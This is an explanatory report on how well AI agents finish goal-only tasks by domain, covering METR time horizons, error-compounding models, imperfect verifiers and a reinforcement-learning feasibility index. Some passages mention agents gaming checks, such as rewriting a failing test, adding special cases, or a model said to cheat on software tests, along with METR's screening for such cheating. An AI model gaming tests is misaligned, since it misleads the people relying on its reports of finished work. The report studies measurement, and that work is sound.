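# How far AI agents can complete open-ended tasks from a goal alone, by domain

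## What a goal-only task is and how completion is judged

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop with tools. The model picks an action, such as running a command, opening a web page or editing a file. Software carries out the action, and the model reads the result and picks again, until it stops or runs out of budget. The loop lets an agent see one approach fail and try another, which a chatbot that answers once cannot do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does not count a system without this loop as an agent.

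The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reserves "harness" for the layer that turns the model's text into actions and "scaffold" for the added tools and services, while Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the two words interchangeably. The distinction matters little for measurement, since any test of an agent scores the model and its software together.

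A goal-only task gives an agent a result to reach, inputs and limits, but no steps or later instructions. The agent has to make the plan that a chatbot's user would supply piece by piece. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) distinguishes autonomy, or working without follow-up prompts, from the ability to break a high-level objective into parts and adapt the plan over time. Anyone can configure an agent to work autonomously, but that doesn't ensure it will finish the job, and success varies greatly between kinds of work. One possible explanation is that only some kinds of work give a quick, clear sign that the result is right.

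Some goal-only tasks are also open-ended, meaning that many routes or results would be acceptable and the agent must decide what a good result is. An agent completes a task end to end when it delivers the whole result and no human does or repairs any part of it. This standard is strict, but it matches how digital work succeeds or fails in practice. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes that success or failure as a matter of end-to-end outcomes rather than plausibility.

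Work that functions can still be far from finished. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, describes a small study of this in *Research Update* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, attempted 18 real jobs from two open-source software projects and passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of its submissions and found none that a maintainer could accept unchanged. Even the four that had passed the tests needed, by a rough estimate, 26 minutes of repair each, on jobs that had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. Much stronger models have since replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the figures are now useful only as an illustration of the gap between working code and finished work.

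Tests of this kind go back to 2023, when Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at ARC Evals (now METR) published *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They gave four agents twelve goals, ranging from finding a password in a file system to phishing a consenting student's login. Human overseers checked actions with side effects and marked each run complete, partially complete or not complete. The agents finished only the easiest tasks.

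### Three instructions

"Make this failing test pass", "answer this research question" and "run this shop at a profit" are all goal-only tasks, and they have little else in common.

A software test is a small program that runs another program and reports whether it behaves as expected. An agent given a failing test must find the fault, choose which files to change and decide how to change them, but the test already defines success. The agent can run the test itself as often as it likes, usually getting a result in seconds or minutes. Even when the test passes, the new code may be unreadable or may break something that no test covers. The agent may also cheat, for instance by rewriting the test or adding a special case that satisfies it without fixing the fault.

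Given a research question, an agent has to decide what the question means, which evidence counts, which method fits and when it has done enough. If the question has a short factual answer, such as a company's revenue in a given quarter, a program can compare the reply with a reference. Otherwise a competent reader has to judge the reply, and competent readers differ. Anthropic notes that what counts as comprehensive or well-sourced depends on whether the product is a market scan, a check before an acquisition or a scientific report. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues, without measuring it, that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer must first reconstruct the author's reasoning. The errors that go unnoticed would then be mostly in plausible work that a tired researcher approves without checking closely.

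An instruction to run a shop at a profit leaves nearly everything open: what to sell, at what price, from which supplier, whether to hire staff and how to treat them. Even "profit" has to be measured over some period, with some limits on how it is made. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, reports that the company Andon Labs gave an agent this instruction along with a three-year lease in San Francisco. The accounts will eventually show whether the shop made money, but not whether the agent managed it well, because a good location or a lucky month can produce the same profit as good management, and nobody knows what a competent human would have earned in the same premises.

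### Long, underspecified, hard to check

People tend to call all such tasks "complex", which runs together three properties that can occur separately.

A task's length is the amount of connected work it requires. METR measures length by how long a skilled human would take, and expresses an agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task the agent completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading this as the time an agent can run alone, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them side by side. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.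 METR's own tasks are long in this sense, but they are well specified and easy for a program to score. A rising time horizon is therefore evidence that agents can handle longer tasks when the other two difficulties, unclear goals and results that are hard to score, are mostly absent.

An underspecified task leaves out a detail that the right result depends on, and that detail can be tiny. Anthropic describes tasks in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs, that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the scoring program checked only one location. An agent could follow the instructions and still fail. An open-ended task has several acceptable answers, whereas the requester of an underspecified task may want exactly one and has not said which.

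The difficulty of checking is how much work it takes to tell a right result from a wrong one, and it has no fixed relation to the work of producing the result. Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, points to tasks that are much easier to verify than to solve, such as Sudoku. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) explains that the time to solve such a puzzle grows exponentially with its size, while the time to check a solution grows only polynomially. Checking the answer to a factual recall question, by contrast, takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. Other tasks can be harder to check than to do. A short, fully specified piece of code may be simple to write, but *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) points out that establishing that it has no security holes may take a full audit.

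The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models the human effort *H* that a novel and hard-to-check task demands as

*H* ∼ (ν + *c*ᵥ)*E*,

where *E* stands for the size of the task, ν for its novelty and *c*ᵥ for the cost of checking. Better checking lowers *c*ᵥ. It leaves ν*E* alone, because a perfect checker can reject a wrong answer without helping anyone work out what the right one should have been. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) seems at first to hold the opposite: people can safely hand over a task that nobody could fully specify, provided they can afford to verify the result, as with mathematical proofs. But "specify" there means codifying how to do the work, as older automation required. A goal-only instruction dispenses with that kind of specification. It still has to convey what the person wants.

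### Ways of counting success

An agent can end its run by claiming "your flight has been booked," but the outcome, in Anthropic's example, is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. Evaluators have roughly four ways to check such a claim.

A program check runs tests or compares the result with a reference. It is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it can reject good work and accept bad work. Claude Opus 4.5 once "failed" a flight-booking task because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. In software, accepting bad work is probably the more common error. In a March study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repair jobs scored by tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even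 after METR adjusted for inconsistency among reviewers. Some patches had poor style, while others broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem. The newest model tested dates from 2025, and the agents had a single attempt with no feedback, so METR does not present the gap as a fundamental limit on agents' abilities.

A rubric is a list of criteria that a person or an automated judge (another model) marks one by one. It can cover qualities that no test captures, but vague criteria lead to inconsistent marks, and a model's marks need regular comparison with an expert's. In an expert comparison, a competent person judges whether the agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. The Remote Labor Index, a test built on freelance projects, uses this method. Real-world outcomes, such as a sale or a regulator's approval, come closest to what the requester cares about, but they also depend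 on luck and other people.

Expert judgement is also noisy. As a control, METR gave the same maintainers human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of them, but rated them on average about 90% of the way to an acceptable patch. The full-pass rate, the share of tasks on which every requirement is met, measures how often someone could use the result as it is, while the average score measures how much of the work is done. An agent that meets nine out of ten requirements on every task has an average score of 90% and a full-pass rate of zero.

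The measured success rate also depends on how repeated attempts are counted. If an agent succeeds three times in four and the attempts are independent, the chance that three attempts all succeed is 0.75³, about 42%, while the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%. The higher figure is useful only if a person or program can identify a successful attempt.

"Completed with one intervention" describes what an agent and a person did together, rather than what the agent did alone. An intervention is any human act during the run that supplies information, corrects the agent or does part of the work. A count alone doesn't show whether the person supplied a forgotten password or the idea that rescued the project. The count also depends on which interventions are included. In a trial in which an agent published an iPhone app, people stepped in five times, and Kapoor and colleagues classed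 one of those interventions as avoidable.

### Four features of a domain

Four features of a kind of work affect whether an agent can finish it alone. The first is the clarity of the success signal, or how easy it is to tell whether a result is right or wrong. The second is the speed of feedback, or how soon one can tell. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* gives the example of thalidomide, which chemists could synthesise before biologists could verify its long-term effects. The third is reversibility, or how easily someone can undo a mistake. The fourth is whether the agent can do the work through text and code, which can matter a great deal. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) put time horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those for software and research tasks, partly because models perceived screens poorly.

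| Instruction | Clarity of signal | Speed of feedback | Reversibility | Reach through text and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make this failing test pass | High, within what the test covers | Seconds to minutes | High: restore the old code | Complete |
| Answer this research question | Low, unless a reference answer exists | Hours to months | High until someone acts on the answer | Good, unless it needs a physical experiment |
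| Run this shop at a profit | Clear figure, uncertain cause | Weeks to months | Low: money spent, staff hired | Partial |

The features interact. Where errors are serious and hard to spot, a 50% success rate is of little use, and METR suggests that some tasks of this sort need 98% or more before automation is worthwhile. The features also tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them explain a high success rate. Software has all four, but it is also where developers can most easily train models against automatic scores, so a high success rate there may reflect years of such training as much as anything inherent in the task.

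### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show what follows from an assumption, such as a constant error rate, but not whether real work satisfies it. Machine-scored tests can be repeated many times and allow fair comparisons between models, but they only cover tasks precise enough for a program to score. Those tasks are also the easiest to train for, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced time horizons, acknowledges that realistic tasks rarely have automatic scoring. Such tests can also understate ability when a small budget or a website's anti-robot check stops an otherwise capable agent. Human judges can assess work that no program can score, but their verdicts are slow, expensive and partly inconsistent. An open-world evaluation, in which researchers follow one long run in a realistic setting and read its logs, can establish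 that something is possible. However, a single success gives no success rate or fair ranking of agents, and human help makes it unclear how much the agent did itself. Records of everyday use show what people hand over and how often they step in, but people choose tasks they expect to go well, and logs seldom show whether the result was right. Controlled experiments on instructions or supervision can isolate a cause by removing one detail from a request or adding a reviewer, though they usually use smaller and tidier tasks than the real work.

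## Theory: how errors add up and why checkable results help

A long task can defeat an agent even when none of its steps is hard. Suppose a task has *n* steps and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so that an error at one makes an error at the next neither more nor less likely, and that a single error spoils the result. The chance that the whole task succeeds is then

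*P* = *p*ⁿ.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time. If it also catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors, uncorrected errors fall from 1% of steps to 0.1%, and its chance of success rises to about 90%. Making a tenth as many errors in the first place would have the same effect.

Checks help more during a task than at the end. An agent that can test only the finished result has to start again after each failure. With a 37% chance of success per run, it needs up to five runs for a 90% chance of at least one success. For a task of 500 steps, the chance per run drops to 0.7%, and the same agent would need about 350 runs. An agent that repairs nine errors in ten as it goes would still finish those 500 steps on the first try 61% of the time. Quick checks on intermediate work therefore help much more on long tasks than on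 short ones, and software development allows such checks at almost every step.

### The half-life model

Nobody can count the steps in a real task. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids the problem by measuring length in human working time, as METR does. He assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the agent's chance of failing in the next minute of the task, given that it has not failed yet, is always the same. Success then declines with the length *t* in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

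*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀).

*T*₅₀ is the agent's half-life, or 50% time horizon. The formula is *p*ⁿ in other units. With 99% accuracy per step, the half-life is 69 steps, because 0.99⁶⁹ is almost exactly one half.

Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to produce two days' work. The model also fixes how far the horizon shrinks when someone demands more reliability. Setting *S*(*t*) to 0.8 gives

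*T*₈₀ = *T*₅₀ × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 *T*₅₀.

The 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% one, and each further "nine" of reliability divides it by ten again.

Ord tested the idea on METR's published results for 170 tasks. METR fits a curve to an agent's successes against human working time and calculates the agent's horizons from that curve. The best agent in that data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted 0.32 given the noise. His curve also fitted the agents about as well overall as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any subtask fails the whole task, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from their mistakes.

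### Where the model fails

Claude Opus 4.5, released later in 2025, fits much less well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's estimates as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 0.09. A half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes and a 94% success rate on 27-minute tasks. Some of the gap may be noise, since METR had few long tasks and distrusted the upper end of its 50% estimate. The figures also come from METR's original suite. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger suite in January, the horizons changed somewhat but generally stayed within the old margins of error. Still, the ratio is less than a third of the predicted one, and there are two obvious possible explanations.

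One possible explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Ord noted in a footnote to his original paper that averaging several decay curves with different half-lives gives a curve that drops quickly at first and then flattens out. An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on a quarter of the tasks, because they need something it is bad at, and of eight hours on the rest. Each task has a constant hazard, yet the combined curve has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 41 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 25 minutes, nearly the figures for Opus 4.5. The hard tasks lower the success rate at short lengths, while the others keep it fairly high at long lengths.

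The other possible explanation is that errors are not independent. Suppose nine runs in ten contain no errors, and in the tenth the agent has misread the goal and goes wrong at 10% of its steps. The average error rate is still 1% per step, but 90% of runs get through 100 steps without an error, instead of the 37% expected if errors were independent, and nearly as many get through 1,000. Errors can also be linked in ways that make long tasks harder. A wrong assumption in an early file may cause a dozen later faults, so an agent that has made one error is more likely to make another.

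In January 2026 Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the hazard change as the task goes on,

*S*(*t*) = exp[−(*t*/λ)^κ],

where λ sets the timescale and κ the direction of the change. When κ is 1 the hazard is constant, and when it is below 1 the hazard falls. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord then withdrew his hypothesis. Agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate", wrote Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He had expected Opus 4.5 to have a κ close to the human value, which would have explained its odd pair of horizons, and was puzzled that the estimate came out much like those of other agents.

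The choice of curve matters a lot to anyone who needs reliability. The table applies both formulas to an agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with κ = 0.6, Ord's summary figure for agents.

| Required success rate | Horizon with a constant hazard | Horizon with κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 15 seconds |

METR's own curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's but predicts different success rates for very short and very long tasks. Ord estimates that the 99% horizons differ by a factor of twenty and calls them "deeply uncertain". Determining which curve is right would take thousands of easy tasks, because agents rarely fail them.

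Horizon curves cannot show whether an agent's hazard really falls as it works. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that when the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% one, as with Opus 4.5, METR's kind of curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task, provided tasks differ enough in difficulty. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. Zhao's median estimate for the leading models in METR's original data was that succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a task of only about 1.3 hours. This suggests that the hazard rises within the task, as it would if errors compounded.

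It could equally mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. Zhao also says the data cannot verify the assumptions behind the estimate. No leading model clearly shows the effect on METR's larger suite when Zhao keeps only the tasks that people were actually timed on. The evidence that tasks vary is stronger. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which the agent either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. An agent's success rate on a suite of tasks is therefore a poor guide to its chance of completing any particular task.

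### What a checker adds to repeated attempts

A verifier lets the agent make several attempts instead of the single one assumed so far. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *s* and the verifier is perfect, *k* attempts produce a right answer with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ. With a success rate of 20% and ten attempts, that is about 89%. Without a verifier, the user would have ten answers, about two of them right, and no way of telling which.

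Real checkers make mistakes. Take one that passes every right answer and also 10% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 attempts, 20 are right and pass, while 8 of the 80 wrong ones pass too. The share of accepted answers that are right is

*s* / [*s* + (1 − *s*)*f*] = 0.20 / 0.28 ≈ 71%,

where *f* is the rate at which wrong answers pass. An agent that stops at the first accepted answer, with ten attempts allowed, will deliver a right answer 69% of the time, a wrong one 27% of the time and nothing in the remaining 4%. More attempts do not help. They shrink only the last group, and the share of right answers can never go above 71%. With a perfect checker it would approach 100%.

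The same checker does much worse on harder problems. If only 2% of attempts succeed, 200 attempts with a perfect checker give a 98% chance of a right answer, but if the checker passes 10% of wrong answers, only 17% of the answers it accepts are right. A checker's usefulness depends on how small that error rate is compared with the agent's success rate, so a test suite that is adequate for routine repairs may be nearly useless for problems at the edge of the agent's ability. Rejecting right answers does less damage, since a checker that rejects half of them and never passes a wrong one only makes the agent try about twice as often. For this purpose, a proof checker that is strict about form is far better than a lenient reader.

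Retrying helps less when attempts are not independent. An agent that always solves the same fifth of its tasks and never solves the others has an average success rate of 20%, and ten attempts with a perfect checker still leave it at 20%. Real agents fall somewhere between this case and the formula's 89%, and the 83% of unanimous runs in METR's data suggest that they are often closer to 20% than the formula implies. Attempts differ more when the agent sees why the last one failed, so a checker that returns an error message is more useful than one that returns only "wrong".

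Repeated attempts also produce more work to check. Li Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, an economist at Texas A&M University, separates producing a first version of something from judging whether it is right, and writes the share of output that anyone can check as

φ = min{1, *m* + (1 − *m*)*V*/(κ*G*)}.

Here *G* is the volume of output, *m* the share of the checking that a machine can do, *V* the available human capacity and κ the human effort needed to check each item (unrelated to Hamilton's κ). If machines can do a fifth of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, 60% of the output is checked. If the agent then doubles its output, the checked share falls to 40%. If a machine can do all the checking, the share stays at 100% however much the agent produces. Gan's equation describes only checking capacity, not how many of the unchecked items are wrong. It does show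 why the arithmetic of repeated attempts applies so poorly to judgement tasks. Someone has to read all ten versions of a legal memo carefully, which can remove the advantage of using an agent instead of a lawyer.

### The same check during training

A verifier can help even if it isn't available while the agent works, because the developer may have used one to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Because training takes so many attempts, scoring has to be fast and inexpensive. A developer can score a programming exercise by running tests, but may have to wait years to score strategic advice.

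This predicts that domains with checkable results receive more training, and that agents become better at them as a result. This mechanism is separate from the one in the previous section, because repeated attempts require a checker during the task, whereas training changes the model itself, which may then do well on similar tasks that nobody can check. Ability also need not stop at the level of the best human workers when a reward is verifiable, as Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) point out in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, citing the Go program that learned without human games.

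The line between trainable and untrainable work is blurred. Developers can extend reinforcement learning to writing and analysis by training on people's preferences or by having a second model mark each attempt against a rubric. But these rewards leak in the sense used above, and a leak does more harm in training than in a single task. If 20% of attempts succeed and the checker passes 10% of the wrong ones, 29% of the rewarded attempts are wrong. If the checker passes the same type of wrong answer each time, the model learns to produce that type.

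### The RL Feasibility Index

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have tried to work out which jobs this mechanism favours. Their RL Feasibility Index covers the tasks in O\*NET, a database of what people do in each of 894 American occupations. They gave a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, each task with its occupation and a rubric, and obtained valid scores for 17,893 of the 17,951 tasks. The model first decided whether the task needs a physical body. If so, the task scored zero, which happened to 43.9% of them. The model rated the others from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, writing a short justification before each number:

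- how far anyone can verify the result;
- how cheaply software can simulate the setting;
- whether the relevant information is available in digital form;
- how much the task varies from one instance to the next;
- how many decisions depend on earlier ones;
- how frequent and specific the feedback is;
- whether the agent can use text-based tools;
- whether the task leaves a product that someone can inspect.

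A task's index is its average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

Among tasks that don't need a body, variability got the lowest average rating (4.4), followed by verification (5.2), while tools and inspectable products got the highest (6.6 each). If the ratings are right, most digital work already produces something that can be inspected, and the difficulty is judging its quality. Data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks have the highest indices of any occupation, at 75 or 76. Computer and mathematical work is the highest broad group at 56, followed by office and administrative support at 53.

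The index also differs from older measures of how exposed jobs are to AI, which mostly estimate whether a language model could save time. Its correlation with the best-known of these is 0.91 across all occupations, but much of that comes from physical work, which both measures rate low. Without physical tasks, the correlation is only 0.38. The two measures differ mostly on knowledge work and creative work, such as physics, editing and writing, where a model saves time but its output is hard to verify.

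These scores are a language model's forecasts, and nobody in the study watched an agent attempt any of the tasks. The researchers prompted Gemini to consider methods that are available now or plausible within five years. Their prompt also stated that reinforcement learning works best where results are verifiable, so the index assumes the training explanation and cannot be evidence for it. Two other models ranked occupations very similarly, with correlations of about 0.97, which suggests that the scores don't depend much on the choice of model. The scores could still be wrong, because all three models used the same rubric and could make the same mistakes about, for example, what payroll clerks do. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink acknowledge that the scores have yet to be compared with observed automation.

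The equal weighting is also questionable. A task rated 10 on seven dimensions and 1 on verification would get an index of 87.5, higher than any occupation in the study, even though a developer would have no dependable reward to train on. Something of this sort may lie behind a strange result for mental health counsellors, who come out above the median occupation although the rubric's own example of work that resists verification is psychotherapy. (Physical occupations pull the median down, which probably explains part of it.)

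### Is checkability the cause?

Software is easy to check, but it also has text-based tools, an enormous public record of finished work and discussion, and developers who want to automate their own jobs. Any of these could explain why agents succeed at software, and a simple comparison with a field such as interior design can't show which ones matter.

Plentiful training data may partly result from checkability, so these two explanations are not fully independent. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite an economic model by Farboodi and colleagues in which verifiability is one of the main factors determining how much useful training data a task generates. For example, an agent can keep producing solved programming exercises if a program can check its solutions. Access to text-based tools, however, is almost unrelated to the other dimensions in the index, because plenty of work, such as editing,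 happens entirely in text but is hard to verify. Such work makes a fairer test of the explanations. If agents do as well at editing and legal drafting as at programming, text-based tools explain their success, but if they do worse, checkability or data is the more likely cause.

Comparisons within software hold even more factors constant. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests. These patches came from one set of agents, with the same tools and the same kind of public data, and the agents did better on the part of the job that a program scores than on the rest. The training explanation predicts this pattern, but so does the fact that passing tests is a weaker requirement than satisfying a maintainer. The finding therefore supports the explanation without establishing it.

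The evidence also has a selection problem. Machine-scored tests leave out whatever a program can't score, so strong measured performance would appear mainly in checkable domains even if agents were equally good everywhere. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, observes that METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas office work is tied to other tasks and people, and its goals may change along the way. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that mechanical scoring favours clear-cut tasks even within computing, and that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work.

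The last objection is that checkability makes agents better at tests but may not make them more useful. Kapoor and colleagues argue that anything precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for. They note that training exercises increasingly resemble the tests, and that leading platforms such as Harbor are used for both, so a model may have practised on tasks very like the ones it is later tested on. Its score then rises faster than the ability the test is meant to measure. METR gave a similar warning about its own study of Anthropic in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), but cautioned that the index behind the estimate measures easily verified tasks and could exaggerate the real improvement.

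## Task-length tests in software, AI research and cybersecurity

METR's time horizons are probably the best-known measure of how much work an agent can finish alone. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks whose results a program can score, so they measure how far agents get when success is easy to check. In November 2026 METR added results on work that needs judgement, which allows a rough comparison between the two kinds of work.

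### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. One task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics processor, which Lee reports takes a programmer about eight hours. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which a single very slow attempt affects less than it would the ordinary average. For attempts of two and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five.

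The people METR hires have little or no prior knowledge of the project, so a "two-hour" task is one that takes a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knows the code well might need much less time.

METR then connects the model to a scaffold and uses a small set of practice tasks to fix failures unrelated to ability. The agent makes six independent attempts at each test task, within limits on time and text processed. A program scores the attempts. Other models and keyword searches flag possible cheating, staff look for more by hand, and several people review the flagged attempts before METR finalizes the scores. The process typically takes at least one or two weeks.

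The last step is to fit a curve to the scores. METR uses a logistic curve, which starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones:

*S*(*t*) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*T*₅₀)^β].

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *T*₅₀ the 50% horizon and β the steepness of the fall. Setting *S*(*t*) to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon,

*T*₈₀ = *T*₅₀ × 4^(−1/β).

If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A lower β means a flatter curve and a wider gap between the two horizons. Claude Opus 4.5's original 80% horizon was less than a tenth of its 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6.

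An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length, even at its 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Horizons up to spring 2026

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. The first five rows of the table come from that revision and predate a correction METR made in March. Lee gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives the figure for Claude Mythos Preview. METR obtains the ranges by repeatedly drawing a random sample of its tasks and attempts and refitting the curve.

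| Model | 50% horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
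| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | Beyond what the suite can measure reliably |

In the January data, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Both figures depend on which tasks are in the suite. The old suite gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods. Switching to the new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the measured growth faster. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and says it did not select them by a rigid rule.

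By spring, METR's task suite was almost too easy to measure the strongest models. METR needs tasks that an agent fails as well as tasks it solves to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time, but only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to about eight or 20 hours.

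Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive to time. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for several weeks to attempt one. METR was already limiting this expense in January, when it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the other 26.

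### The November 2026 update

On 20 November, METR extended its tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers public models and abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. Outsiders can also test public models, which is an advantage over METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic two weeks earlier. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from that study, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

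The update includes tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still improving exponentially but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding.

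Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Estimates solve the problem of cost, but they make a time horizon a less reliable measure of how long the work takes people. If a task is estimated to take a person 80 hours but would really take 40, an agent that completes it gets credit for twice as much work as it did.

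In an independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it may rest on a few attempts or on a guess. Allowing for this uncertainty made the ranges around the models' horizons 14% wider. The effect would be larger if all the human times were wrong in the same direction. An error as big as the usual difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a ten-hour horizon could really be about four hours or 23.

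METR averages the times of successful human attempts only, which makes tasks that many people fail look shorter than they are. Accounting for the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Errors in the human times can therefore make agents look worse as well as better.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. This is expected if the errors affect all tasks about equally, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change the growth rate. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler points to one possible bias that could change the trend and can't be tested with the public data, which is that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. They would have finished sooner, making the hardest tasks look too short and the growth in horizons look slower than it is.

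### Tasks that need judgement

METR also gave the models tasks that a program cannot easily grade. In one, the models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful.

Designing an evaluation is a good example of a judgement task because a flawed design can easily look right. The designer has to choose an ability worth measuring, find a task that really requires it, write instructions that a capable agent will understand, and score the results in a way that is hard to exploit. People find this difficult too. In its January revision, METR removed 15 of its original tasks and redefined 40 others, generally because the description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring contained errors. METR had already used these tasks in published research. How badly the models did therefore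 depends on how often a first draft by one of METR's own researchers would pass the same review.

Newsroom America also reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas models of a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Since none of the designs was found useful, the bar is probably a minimum standard that a design can meet without METR wanting to run it.

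Grades like these also can't produce a doubling time, because they have no unit. Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is an improvement, but nobody can say whether it is as large as the improvement in coding over the same year. Faisal adds that METR has only a few judgement tasks. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on hard-to-verify work.

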